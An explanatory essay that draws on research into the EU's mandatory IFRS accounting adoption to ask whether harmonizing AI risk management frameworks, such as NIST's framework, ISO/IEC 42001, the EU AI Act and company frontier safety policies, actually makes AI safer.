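# Does harmonizing AI risk management frameworks make AI safer? Evidence from common accounting standards

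## Accounting standards, AI risk frameworks and the question

Harmonization is the deliberate alignment of rules or frameworks across jurisdictions or organizations. AI risk management frameworks set out how a developer should find, assess and limit the harm its systems might do. Governments, standards bodies and companies are aligning these frameworks, and many of them expect this to make AI safer. If every jurisdiction required the same risk process, AI might become safer, or developers might carry on much as before and produce the same documents everywhere.

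The AI frameworks are too new to show on their own whether harmonizing them makes AI safer, since the oldest of the main four dates from January 2023. Common accounting standards have a longer record. In 2005 the European Union required thousands of companies to switch to one international set of reporting rules. Many other countries did the same at different times, and researchers have been measuring the effects since then.

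AI policy already borrows from accounting. *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, describes the checking of company accounts as "an obvious referent for AI assurance". One body writes the accounting standards, an independent auditor checks a company's accounts against them, and a regulator oversees the process. PwC, which has a commercial interest because it sells audits, urged policymakers to treat financial reporting as the "gold standard". The White House took up the same tools in September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord promising internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports.

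### Common accounting standards

An accounting standard is a rule for turning a company's business into figures that outsiders can read. It determines what counts as an asset or a debt, when a sale becomes revenue, and what the company must explain in the notes. These choices can greatly change reported profit. If a carmaker spends €50 million on developing an engine, its profit falls by €50 million that year under a rule that treats the money as a current cost, but by €5 million a year under a rule that treats it as an asset and spreads the cost over ten years of sales. An investor comparing two carmakers under different rules has to undo this difference first, and the accounts may not give enough detail to do so.

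Countries traditionally wrote their own such rules, known as local GAAP ("generally accepted accounting principles"). International Financial Reporting Standards, or IFRS, are the shared alternative. *“America First” Accounting Standards?* (Davies, 2025) traces them to a committee that standard-setters from several countries formed in 1973. Through the 1980s and 1990s, only a few smaller countries adopted its standards, then called International Accounting Standards (IAS). A reorganization in 2001 created the current International Accounting Standards Board and gave the standards their current name. The United States never switched. In 2002 it began a long effort to bring its own GAAP closer to IFRS, but by 2012 it had lost interest in adopting them. Since 2007 it has let foreign companies on its exchanges report under IFRS without converting their figures to US GAAP. More than 140 jurisdictions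 now require companies to apply IFRS, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The EU's decision to require IFRS did the most to make it a world standard. ICAEW's *The effects of mandatory IFRS adoption in the EU* (2015), a research review by a British accountants' institute, reports that the EU was worried that fragmented capital markets made it expensive for companies to raise money, and that earlier directives had done too little to align accounts. Some European companies had already turned to US GAAP. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1606/2002* (2002) therefore required every company with securities on a regulated EU market to use IFRS for its consolidated accounts, which treat a parent and its subsidiaries as one business. The rule applied to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2005, but member states could wait until 2007 for companies that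 had only bonds on the market, and for some that already used another internationally accepted set of standards for a listing outside the EU. About 7,250 companies reported under the new rules in 2005, according to ICAEW.

The regulation's stated aim was "a high degree of transparency and comparability of financial statements". Its preamble required member states to take appropriate measures to ensure compliance, and the European Commission planned to work with national securities regulators on a common approach to enforcement. Each member state therefore remained responsible for enforcing the shared European text.

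### AI risk management frameworks

An AI risk management framework is a set of steps for dealing with the harm that AI systems may cause. An organization following one typically lists its systems, works out who they could harm and how, tests for those harms, decides what to fix or hold back, and monitors the systems after release. It also names the people responsible and keeps records. An accounting standard governs how a business is described, whereas a risk framework governs part of how the business operates, with reports as a by-product. A risk framework could therefore affect safety more directly, but outsiders have a harder time seeing whether anyone follows it.

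Four instruments recur in the debate, and they differ in legal force and in what they cover.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released on 26 January 2023 and is now revising. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes its four functions. Roughly, "govern" means setting policies and responsibilities, "map" means identifying the setting in which a system will work and the risks that arise there, "measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. A companion document from July 2024 adds twelve risk areas for generative AI and more than two hundred suggested actions. The framework keeps its old name, although a presidential order has required US agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "AI" since September 2026 (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence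 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. It prescribes processes for running an organization but does not set a level of performance that an AI system must reach. ISO calls the approach "process-oriented" and says the standard is for organizations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. An annex contains 38 controls. A company can hire an accredited body to certify that it meets the standard. According to Dhiman, a certificate typically lasts three years, with yearly audits.

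The EU AI Act is binding law, in force since August 2024. It sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. The European Commission's summary, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring, and high-risk uses such as exam scoring, job application sorting and safety components in transport. Article 9 requires a risk-management system for high-risk AI, but this duty has not yet taken effect. Dhiman reports that amendments agreed in May 2026 moved the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety law covers. Separate obligations for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025.

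Frontier safety frameworks are policies that AI developers publish for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. The first appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework. Four more joined later, and METR counts twelve that have published one. The companies can change their frameworks whenever they like. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026.

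### From a shared text to fewer harms

For harmonization to make AI safer by way of these frameworks, roughly six things have to happen.

1. The texts have to agree in substance. They fail here if "risk assessment" means a battery of dangerous-capability tests in one framework and a filled-in form in another. They also fail if the only wording everyone can accept is too weak to matter.
2. Developers have to adopt the shared text, including the developers whose systems carry the most risk. If only companies that already worked this way sign up, nothing has happened yet.
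3. Practice has to change. Somebody runs a test that nobody ran before, or a company delays a release because of a result. The typical failure is label adoption, where a company declares that it follows a standard and changes little. A worse one is possible too: staff may drop useful work in order to write the paperwork.
4. The information that comes out has to be comparable. Similar risks should look alike in different developers' reports, and different risks should look different. The second half is easy to lose. If every developer publishes the same reassuring paragraphs, the reports are uniform and a reader can learn nothing from comparing them.
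5. Someone has to act on the information. That may be a customer, an insurer or an investor, or it may be a regulator engaged in enforcement, which means checking by a body that can find and penalize breaches. Reports that nobody reads fail at this point, and so does a regulator that discovers a breach and has no power to respond.
6. Harms have to fall. Even a process that developers follow faithfully may be aimed at the wrong dangers, or the worst accidents may come from developers outside the system.

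A chain of six steps can easily fail even when each step looks sound. If each step had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the chance that all six would hold would be about 26 percent. This figure is only an illustration, and it is probably too low for a company that is willing to improve its testing. Better testing makes that company safer whether or not anyone reads its reports, so it doesn't need steps 4 and 5. Those steps matter for a reluctant company, which needs a reason to do more than the minimum.

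In 2006 the accounting scholar Ray Ball, quoted by ICAEW, thought it naïve to expect uniform standards alone to produce uniform reporting. He argued that the people who prepare accounts and the people who enforce the rules respond mainly to local incentives, which common standards don't change. His reasoning suggests there will be problems at steps 3 and 5. Supporters of the EU mandate could answer that better information changes the incentives, because investors reward companies they can understand.

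### How researchers measure the effect of a standard

Accounting makes it possible to test that disagreement, because many countries adopted the same text at different times. Australia, Hong Kong and South Africa switched together with the EU in 2005, researchers often date Singapore's switch to 2003, and some European companies had switched voluntarily before they had to. The outcomes are also measurable, because share markets produce prices every day. ICAEW's review alone covers about 200 papers. AI safety has no comparable daily measure. The accounting evidence also doesn't cover physical harm, so evidence on that has to come from other fields, such as standards for workplace safety and pollution.

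Two of the usual measures concern investors. One is market liquidity, which means how cheaply and quickly people can trade shares. For example, in 2004 a dealer might buy shares in an invented pump maker in country A at €98 and sell them at €102. An investor who buys a share and immediately sells it again loses the €4 gap, or 4 percent of the middle price. Dealers keep the gap wide partly because the other trader may know something about the company that they do not. A narrower gap is a sign that investors are better informed.

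Cost of capital is the return that investors demand for putting money into a company. If they want 10 percent, a new €100 million factory has to earn €10 million a year to be worth building. If clearer accounts lead them to accept 9 percent, a factory that would earn €9.5 million is also worth building. According to ICAEW, outsiders who fear that insiders will take advantage of them ask for compensation, and better information reduces that fear. Common rules can also help because an investor who has learned to read one country's accounts can then read another's.

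Now let country A make IFRS compulsory in 2005. By 2006 the gap on the pump maker's shares has fallen from 4 percent to 2 percent. It would be tempting to credit the standard with the whole fall. But in country B, which kept its local GAAP, the gap for a similar company fell from 3 percent to 1.5 percent over the same two years, perhaps because electronic trading made all dealing cheaper. Difference-in-differences is the method of subtracting the second change from the first:

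(2 − 4) − (1.5 − 3) = −0.5 percentage points.

By this estimate, the standard accounts for a quarter of the fall. The method works only if the two companies would have changed by the same amount without the new rule, which nobody can observe directly.

A selection effect is a difference between adopters and others that existed before adoption. Suppose country A had let companies choose whether to adopt IFRS, and the volunteers were exporters that already published detailed accounts to attract foreign investors. Their shares would have been easier to trade both before and after the switch, so a simple comparison with the other companies would overstate the benefit of IFRS. Comparing AI developers that hold a certificate with developers that do not has the same problem. A compulsory rule with a fixed date removes much of it, so the 2005 mandate is more informative than the voluntary adoptions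 before it.

It does not remove all of it, because researchers still need a fair comparison group. ICAEW gives the example of a study by Byard, Li and Yu that compared companies forced to switch with companies that had switched earlier by choice. Austria, Germany and Switzerland supplied 72 percent of the comparison companies but only 4 percent of the companies under study. American companies are also an awkward comparison group, because US GAAP was itself moving towards IFRS. ICAEW compares using them to testing the effect of smoking on Europeans against a control group who smoke American cigarettes.

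The main difficulty is timing, because the EU introduced IFRS as part of a wider programme that included new laws on insider trading and company disclosure. Member states also had to ensure compliance with the standards. If shares became easier to trade after 2005, the cause could be the new standards, the stricter checking that came with them in some countries, or both.

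## How far AI risk frameworks have converged, and what is claimed for it

The main AI risk frameworks already agree in outline. The OECD policy paper *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* compares several of them and describes their processes as "similar and sometimes functionally equivalent". Dhiman finds that NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act share five features: they cover a system's whole life cycle, centre on risk management, ask for documentation, ask for human oversight, and extend to suppliers. They differ in legal force, in what they govern and in what they count as a risk. Those differences determine whether the work a company does for one framework also satisfies the others.

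### How the texts grow alike

Some of the agreement comes from shared definitions. According to Dhiman, the AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty both align with the OECD's definition of an AI system. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC, copies the Act's definition almost word for word. Its glossary also takes "objective evidence" from the general vocabulary of quality management, "risk management file" from the standard for medical devices, and "testing" from a standard for software, so engineers from those fields will already know many of the terms.

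A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. NIST has published several that link its framework to international standards. West, Hubbard and Friedman, at the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, used NIST's four functions to compare a wider group of frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's AI Verify, and concluded that they complement each other. Some standards include their own crosswalks. The draft of the first European AI standard had one annex for ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and another for ISO/IEC 42001, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can use such an annex to see which clauses it has probably covered and where it has to do more.

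The bodies that write these texts also adopt each other's work. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the two organizations' joint AI committee adopts some ISO/IEC standards and writes its own where it sees European needs. Legislators also draw on these texts. Colorado's original AI Act allowed companies to base a legal defence on following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Dhiman reports that the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

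### European harmonised standards

The EU has a more formal way of connecting a standard to a law. A harmonised standard, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, translates legal requirements into technical specifications. For AI, the procedure has four stages:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards organizations. It adopted the AI request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law.
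2. The joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21, drafts the text.
3. National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, collect comments in a public enquiry. A formal vote normally follows.
4. The Commission reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

Once the standard is on that list, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the provider meets the legal duties the standard covers and must show why if they disagree. A provider may prove compliance another way, but that is usually harder, so a voluntary standard can work much like a rule.

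European standards also spread beyond the EU. The members of CEN and CENELEC come from 34 countries and must adopt each European standard unchanged as a national standard. These countries include Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye, where the AI Act is not law.

The first standard to complete the procedure is EN 18286, on quality management for providers of AI systems. It mainly supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to run a quality management system. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July. The presumption of conformity dates from 14 October, when the Commission's decision to list the standard came into force, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management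 system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records. Publication alone has no legal effect.

The standard for Article 9, on risk management, is further behind. Its draft, prEN 18228, dates from May 2026, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a German comment period of 11 September to 11 November. As of December 2026, a provider can therefore rely on a harmonised standard for quality management but not yet for risk management.

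The whole programme has been delayed. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists ten areas in which the Commission wanted standards and reports that committee members often struggled to agree on what a standard should cover. Commission officials later blamed the delay mainly on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). EU legislators then postponed the high-risk rules. The preamble to the EU's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) gives late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

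To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that an AI standard could skip the formal vote if its enquiry went well, with the committee dealing with comments in the next version. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure". A text can therefore acquire legal effect before the committee has answered known criticisms of it. Outsiders already had doubts about the process, and the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the Commission about how open and inclusive the drafting was. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that the Ombudsman asked the Commission on 27 November for more transparency.

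### Risk assessment in three frameworks

One row of a typical crosswalk would contain Article 9 of the AI Act, the "map" and "measure" functions of NIST's framework, and clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, which all call for a risk assessment. Engineers at a hypothetical company that sells software for ranking job applicants might test it on past applications and find that it wrongly rejects 12 percent of qualified women and 8 percent of qualified men.

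This test is part of what NIST calls measuring. Before running it, the staff should have mapped which employers use the software, for which jobs, and whether a person reviews the rejections. The 4-point gap matters more if nobody reviews them. Management then decides how to respond. The framework sets no limit for the gap, and no authority checks whether the company ran the test.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company's management to choose a method for rating risks, apply it and keep records. Where a system could seriously affect individuals, the company must also assess that impact. An auditor checks that the method exists and that staff follow it. Because the standard sets no required level of performance, a company that defined a 4-point gap as tolerable could in principle keep its certificate.

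The AI Act classifies the software as high-risk before anyone tests it, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but not those that profile people, as this one does. Article 9 therefore applies, and it also requires measurement. The provider has to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, test the system, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The draft European standard defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. It requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

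The three processes are fairly compatible, and one good test report could serve all of them. But none of them determines whether a gap of 4 points is too large. Discrimination law, which varies by country, may do so.

They differ more in other respects, most of which Dhiman identifies:

| | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary standard with a certificate | Binding law with fines |
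| What it governs | The work of managing risk over a system's life | The organization's management | The system, and the companies that supply or use it |
| What makes a system risky | Measurement in its setting | The organization's own assessment | First a fixed list of uses, then measurement |
| Main evidence | The company's own records | Certificate and audit trail | Technical file and conformity assessment |

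The third row can produce contradictory results. If the company fixes its software and the gap disappears, an assessment under NIST's framework might find a modest risk, while the product is still high-risk under the Act. The reverse can happen with a system that measures badly but whose purpose is not on the list. Dhiman advises recording each verdict separately, so that a favourable measurement never replaces a legal duty. He also warns that treating a voluntary certificate as proof of legal compliance is "a category error with liability consequences".

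The frameworks also differ on whose risk counts. ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are usually those of the organization. The JRC gave this as a main reason why the EU could not just adopt existing ISO/IEC documents. If hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant loses the job but may never find out why, and so never complain. The risk to the company is small, since it loses no lawsuit and no customer. Two teams could therefore complete the same risk assessment form and reach opposite conclusions, because one assessed the danger to the company and the other the danger to applicants. The draft European standard covers only harm to people and expressly excludes risks to the organization. ISO/IEC 42001 partly addresses this difference with its impact assessment.

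### Rules for the most capable models

The Commission's request for standards did not cover the duties for general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, addresses those duties. Companies sign it voluntarily and can then use it to show that they meet their obligations under the Act. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce, describes the code as a bridge until formal standards are available.

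The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Its ten commitments resemble an ISO risk process. A signatory writes a safety framework, identifies risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards. It also commits to protecting the model against theft, reporting to the EU's AI Office, assigning responsibilities, reporting serious incidents and keeping records.

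The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Signatories also have to look for other risks. For each risk, a signatory defines tiers, usually in terms of what a model can do, and must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory has to take further measures before going ahead. Because signatories propose the tiers themselves, two of them can set different tiers and both comply.

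The commitment on responsibilities, for example, divides them into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a typical company, a board committee might oversee the risk, the head of the model team own it, a risk officer monitor it and an internal auditor check the whole arrangement. Signatories must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret this commitment, traces the commitment's three measures to good practice in other safety-critical industries. Fifteen months after the code appeared, the report still found a need for clarification, most of all on how to divide the responsibilities.

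Developers had written their own frameworks before the code existed. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a research memo from Oxford's AI governance initiative and several partner organizations, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk standards. It covers each stage of risk management in turn, using mainly ISO 31000 and its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894, along with standards on product safety and medical devices.

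The two kinds of document differ most in how they define unacceptable risk. Aviation sets a numerical limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The company frameworks mostly describe a dangerous capability in words, such as a model's ability to give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies rarely explain why they chose a threshold or how it relates to the likelihood and severity of harm. It is also unclear whether the same tier means the same level of risk for, say, weapons and automated AI research. Readers therefore cannot tell which of two companies accepts more risk, even if both publish their thresholds.

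Similar gaps appear in the earlier and later stages. International standards prescribe a process for finding risks, including unfamiliar ones, whereas the companies mostly start from a fixed list. They then rely heavily on model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Converting a score, such as 70 percent on a virology test, into a probability that somebody dies takes several further steps, which the frameworks seldom set out.

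In other respects the companies were ahead. Some had channels for reporting serious incidents, which the general ISO standards do not explicitly cover. Others used a simple early test to decide when a model needs a more thorough one, or gave a model extra tools during testing to avoid underestimating its abilities. OpenAI's framework included stress-testing by outsiders, which is rare in the standards. ISO reviews its standards every five years, far less often than Anthropic has revised its framework. Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to combine the rigour of existing standards with the specific methods of the companies' frameworks. Their comparison covers only what the documents contain, not what the companies did.

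### What supporters claim

Arguments for harmonization often run two promises together, that it will save money and that it will reduce harm.

Supporters of harmonization more often promise savings. The OECD expects that interoperability, the ability to use different frameworks together, "would enhance efficiency and reduce enforcement and compliance costs". The ICC, which says it represents more than 45 million companies, argues that national or regional technical requirements raise compliance costs, slow AI adoption and keep small firms out of markets. It wants regional standards to be identical to international ones wherever possible.

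This is plausible, since entering the same information on three forms takes extra work, but measurements are scarce. The OECD's finding rests on a comparison of frameworks, and the ICC gives no figures. Dhiman proposes a single set of controls and records for all three instruments and expects it to cut duplicated work, but leaves measuring the reduction to future research. The EU's experience with late standards is more direct evidence, because lawmakers heard from companies that had to prepare without them. It suggests that companies want a usable standard in time, but doesn't show whether that standard also has to match those of other countries.

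Claims about safety come mainly from standards bodies and researchers. When CEN-CENELEC reported the approval of EN 18286, it promised consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". It went further when it announced the standard's publication, saying "This standard changes everything." It made both statements in the weeks around publication, when there were no results to report. West and colleagues also present alignment as a way to advance AI safety and security worldwide, and cite their comparison of documents as support.

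Ziosi and colleagues make the most developed argument that aligning company frameworks with international standards would make risk management more coherent and effective, and would strengthen the governance of frontier AI. Their evidence from outside AI is that risk standards are "tried and tested in fields such as medical devices, automated vehicles or aviation". Aviation uses common standards and has become very safe, but it also has regulators that can ground an aircraft and investigators who publish the causes of crashes, so it is hard to know how much the standards contributed. It was also hard to separate the effect of common standards from other causes in the EU's accounting reform.

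The time saved by a common reporting format can improve safety only if the developer decides to use it for safety work. Suppose a developer spends 300 hours on each of three reports for three jurisdictions, and a common format cuts the total from 900 hours to 400. If the safety team spends the other 500 hours on testing, it may find a dangerous flaw that it would have missed. The company could instead cut the team, which would leave its products no safer than before. Supporters who argue only from such savings usually don't mention this decision.

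Harmonization could also improve safety without saving anyone money, if the common text requires a company to do more than it did before. The benefit would then come from the strictness of the text, and one country acting alone could get some of it by adopting an equally strict rule.

### The case against a single set of rules

Critics of uniform rules worry first that a text needing broad consent will tend to contain what everybody can accept, and so may settle at the lowest common denominator. The draft European risk management standard fits that description in one respect, since it leaves acceptable levels of risk to the provider. The JRC gave a different reason for leaving such choices open. It argued that standards for many kinds of AI cannot prescribe specific measures or thresholds for every system, but can be strict about how a provider justifies and tests its choices. That is reasonable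 for a standard that has to cover both exam scoring and power grids. The argument is weaker for the most capable models, where a handful of developers face much the same dangers and a common threshold would be easier to define.

Another danger is that standards will codify today's methods before researchers know which of them work. The JRC noted in 2024 that existing international standards did not address many modern systems, including those based on generative AI. By the time a committee has agreed on how to test one generation of models, companies may be selling the next. The draft European standard also requires providers to consider the "state of the art", which the glossary equates with generally accepted good practice, not necessarily with the latest research. That definition is a sensible protection against fads in most industries, but in AI safety the best available method may be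 too new to be generally accepted.

The ICC concedes that standards often develop more slowly than AI, but argues that they can still respond faster than regulation. A standard can also require a process without specifying the method. A requirement to "test for dangerous capabilities with the best available method" will stay useful longer than a list of questions, although it gives an auditor less to check.

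Uniform rules can also spread a mistake. Romano (2014), in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, argues this about the Basel accords, the shared capital rules for banks. If regulators misjudge a risk and every country has the same rule, banks around the world adopt similar business strategies and get into trouble together.

When AI developers all adopt a better testing method, fewer of them miss a danger on average, but the chance that they all miss it can rise. In a hypothetical case, five developers test for the same danger with different methods, each of which has a 40 percent chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. If all five then switch to a single method with a 10 percent chance of missing the danger, the average number of developers that miss it falls from 2 to 0.5. But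 the chance that all five miss it rises to 10 percent, because when the shared method fails, it fails for all of them.

The common method is better for harms that each developer causes separately, such as biased loan decisions. Separate methods may be better for a danger where one developer's warning would be enough to alert the rest. Developers read the same research, so their methods are never fully independent, and the advantage of diversity is smaller than these figures suggest. A shared standard could keep some of that advantage by requiring several different methods. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 already recommend doing so for very uncertain risks.

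The main argument public bodies make for separate rules is that local conditions differ. The JRC thought that international standards built around an organization's objectives were unsuitable for a law about people's health, safety and rights. The draft European standard has an annex partly about how the protection of fundamental rights varies. A harm that courts in one country treat as unlawful discrimination may be legal in another, and no international committee can settle that difference. Supporters of harmonization can respond by agreeing on a common core and letting each jurisdiction add to it. EN 18286 and its annexes come close to this, setting out European requirements and showing where they correspond to ISO/IEC 42001.

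The last objection is that a single set of rules ends competition between rules. Dye and Sunder (2001), in *Why Not Allow FASB and IASB Standards to Compete in the U.S.?*, considered letting American companies choose between US and international accounting standards. Arguments in favour included that competition would help protect standard-setters from interest-group pressure, and that investors could learn something from a company's choice. There is some evidence from AI that experimentation is useful. Incident channels and early-warning tests appeared in company frameworks before they appeared in general risk standards, probably because companies did not have to wait for a committee.

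Dye and Sunder also addressed the usual objection that competition leads to a race to the bottom. This objection has more force in AI safety than in accounting. Investors who distrust a company's accounts can refuse to buy its shares or offer less for them. When a stranger uses an AI model to harm someone, the victim was never the developer's customer and had no chance to choose a developer with stricter rules.

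A dispute in the United States in October 2026 showed that more uniform rules can also be weaker. Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would create federal AI rules and override some state laws. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators of AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

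Such a bill would make the rules more uniform across states, but its effect on protection would depend on each state's existing law. Protection would rise in states without an AI law, where developers would gain duties, and fall in states whose stricter laws the bill overrode, where developers would lose some.

Congress could avoid the loss by making the federal rule a floor, which states may exceed. Companies would then have to track up to fifty sets of additions, which would erase much of the promised saving. A ceiling, which no state may exceed, preserves the saving, but safety then depends on how strict the federal text is. So the cost argument favours a ceiling, while the safety argument usually favours a floor, even when the same people make both. International negotiators would face the same choice. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that Brussels is interested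 in a global AI deal after the US midterm elections.

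## Adopting accounting standards in name or in substance

After governments agree on common standards, each company still has to apply them to its own business. Some companies adopted IFRS as part of a real effort to be open with investors, while others changed little except the name of the standards they said they followed.

### Why one standard can produce different accounts

Accounts are full of estimates, so two companies can follow the same paragraph of the same standard and report different profits. IFRS, for example, treats development spending as an asset once a company can show, among other things, that the project is technically feasible and will probably earn money. Until then, the spending is an expense and reduces that year's profit. Suppose two carmakers each spend €50 million on similar engines, evenly over one year. Managers at one decide that their engine was feasible from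 January, so they record the whole €50 million as an asset. Managers at the other wait until a prototype passes its tests at the end of September, so they record €12.5 million as an asset and take €37.5 million off profit.

Outsiders can't easily tell which judgment was better, because only the companies have the test results and sales forecasts. The decision therefore falls to managers, who know the most but often have a personal interest in the answer. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit has a reason to judge the engine feasible early, while one who expects the unions to ask for a pay rise may prefer to judge it feasible late.

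A stricter rule could remove the choice by treating all development spending as a cost. The two carmakers would then report their spending the same way, but so would a third that had wasted its €50 million on an engine that will never work. Standard-setters leave room for judgment partly so that managers can share what they know with investors, though managers can also use it to mislead them.

How managers apply a common accounting standard depends a good deal on the country they work in. In *A review of the IFRS adoption literature*, De George, Li and Shivakumar (2016) list several influences, including who owns the company, what its contracts say about reported profit, and whether the government taxes that profit. They contrast Britain with Italy. British companies raise money on the share market, so their managers have to persuade investors who don't know them. Many Italian companies belong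 to families and borrow from banks. A bank that has lent to a family for decades can ask directly how the business is doing, so it relies less on published accounts. Regulators also have less reason to police those accounts where few people depend on them.

### Ball's argument that incentives outweigh standards

Ray Ball's doubts about uniform standards rest on differences like these, and he had evidence for his doubts before the EU switched. *Incentives versus standards* (Ball, Robin and Wu, 2003) studied Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which had all taken their accounting rules from British, American or international standards. Accountants widely regard these standards as better than the rules of "code law" countries, such as Germany and France, where accounting rules traditionally come from legislation. But managers and auditors in the four countries had incentives that favoured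 poor reporting. Companies there should therefore have reported better than companies in code-law countries if standards determine the quality of reporting, but not if incentives do.

Ball and his co-authors judged quality by how quickly a change in a company's fortunes, especially a loss, reached its reported profit. Suppose a factory loses its main customer and its owner's share price falls within days. Prompt reporting means writing down the factory's value that year, but managers who don't want to alarm anyone may spread the loss over the next five years. Researchers can detect the difference by checking how much of a fall in share prices shows up in the same year's profits. By this measure, reporting in the four countries was generally no better than in code-law countries.

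The study is strong evidence that good rules are not enough, but weaker evidence that rules don't matter, because nobody can observe how the same companies would have reported under worse rules. The sample is also small, and its four countries differed from the code-law countries in more than their accounting.

The text of a standard can change the figures a company reports. De George and colleagues give the example of Vodafone, which reported a net profit of £6.5 billion for 2005 under IFRS and a net loss of £6.9 billion under British rules. Most of the difference came from goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a company beyond the value of its identifiable assets, which British rules required companies to write off gradually. British Airways lost nearly two-thirds of its reported shareholders' equity when IFRS required it to put pension liabilities on its balance sheet.

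But British Airways had already disclosed those liabilities in its footnotes, so an investor who had read the footnotes learned little from the new balance sheet. Large changes in reported figures are therefore poor evidence that investors have learned anything new, and many researchers have looked at how investors behave instead.

### Serious adopters and label adopters

Early studies of companies that switched voluntarily had conflicting results. Leuz and Verrecchia (summarized by De George and colleagues) examined German companies' accounts for 1997. Only 21 companies in the study used international or US standards, but their shares were cheaper to trade and changed hands more often than shares in companies that used German rules. Daske later studied German companies from 1993 to 2002 and found no sign that switching lowered the cost of capital, which even rose when companies switched.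 He speculated that the companies that switched had become harder to compare with other German companies, most of which still used the local rules.

In *Adopting a Label*, Daske, Hail and colleagues (2013) suspected that averages like these mix two kinds of company. They distinguished "label" adopters from "serious" adopters, which changed standards as part of a wider commitment to transparency, and predicted that investors would respond only to the serious adopters.

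Their voluntary adopters came from 30 countries and switched between 1990 and 2005. Since nobody can observe a manager's sincerity, the researchers looked for changes around the time of the switch that would normally go with more open reporting. They used three measures, which De George and colleagues describe:

- *Reporting incentives.* They combined a company's size, debt, profitability, book value relative to market value, concentration of ownership and share of foreign sales into one score. A company that expands abroad while its founding family sells shares has more strangers to convince.
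- *Reporting behaviour.* They compared accruals with the cash that the business brought in. Accruals are the part of profit that is not yet cash, such as unpaid invoices, and they depend heavily on estimates. A company with €60 million of accruals and €100 million of cash flow has a ratio of 0.6. If the ratio falls to 0.3, managers have less room to shape profit.
- *Outside scrutiny.* They counted the financial analysts who followed the company.

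For each measure, they calculated the change over six years around the switch and split the companies at the median. Companies that moved further towards transparency counted as serious adopters, and the rest as label adopters.

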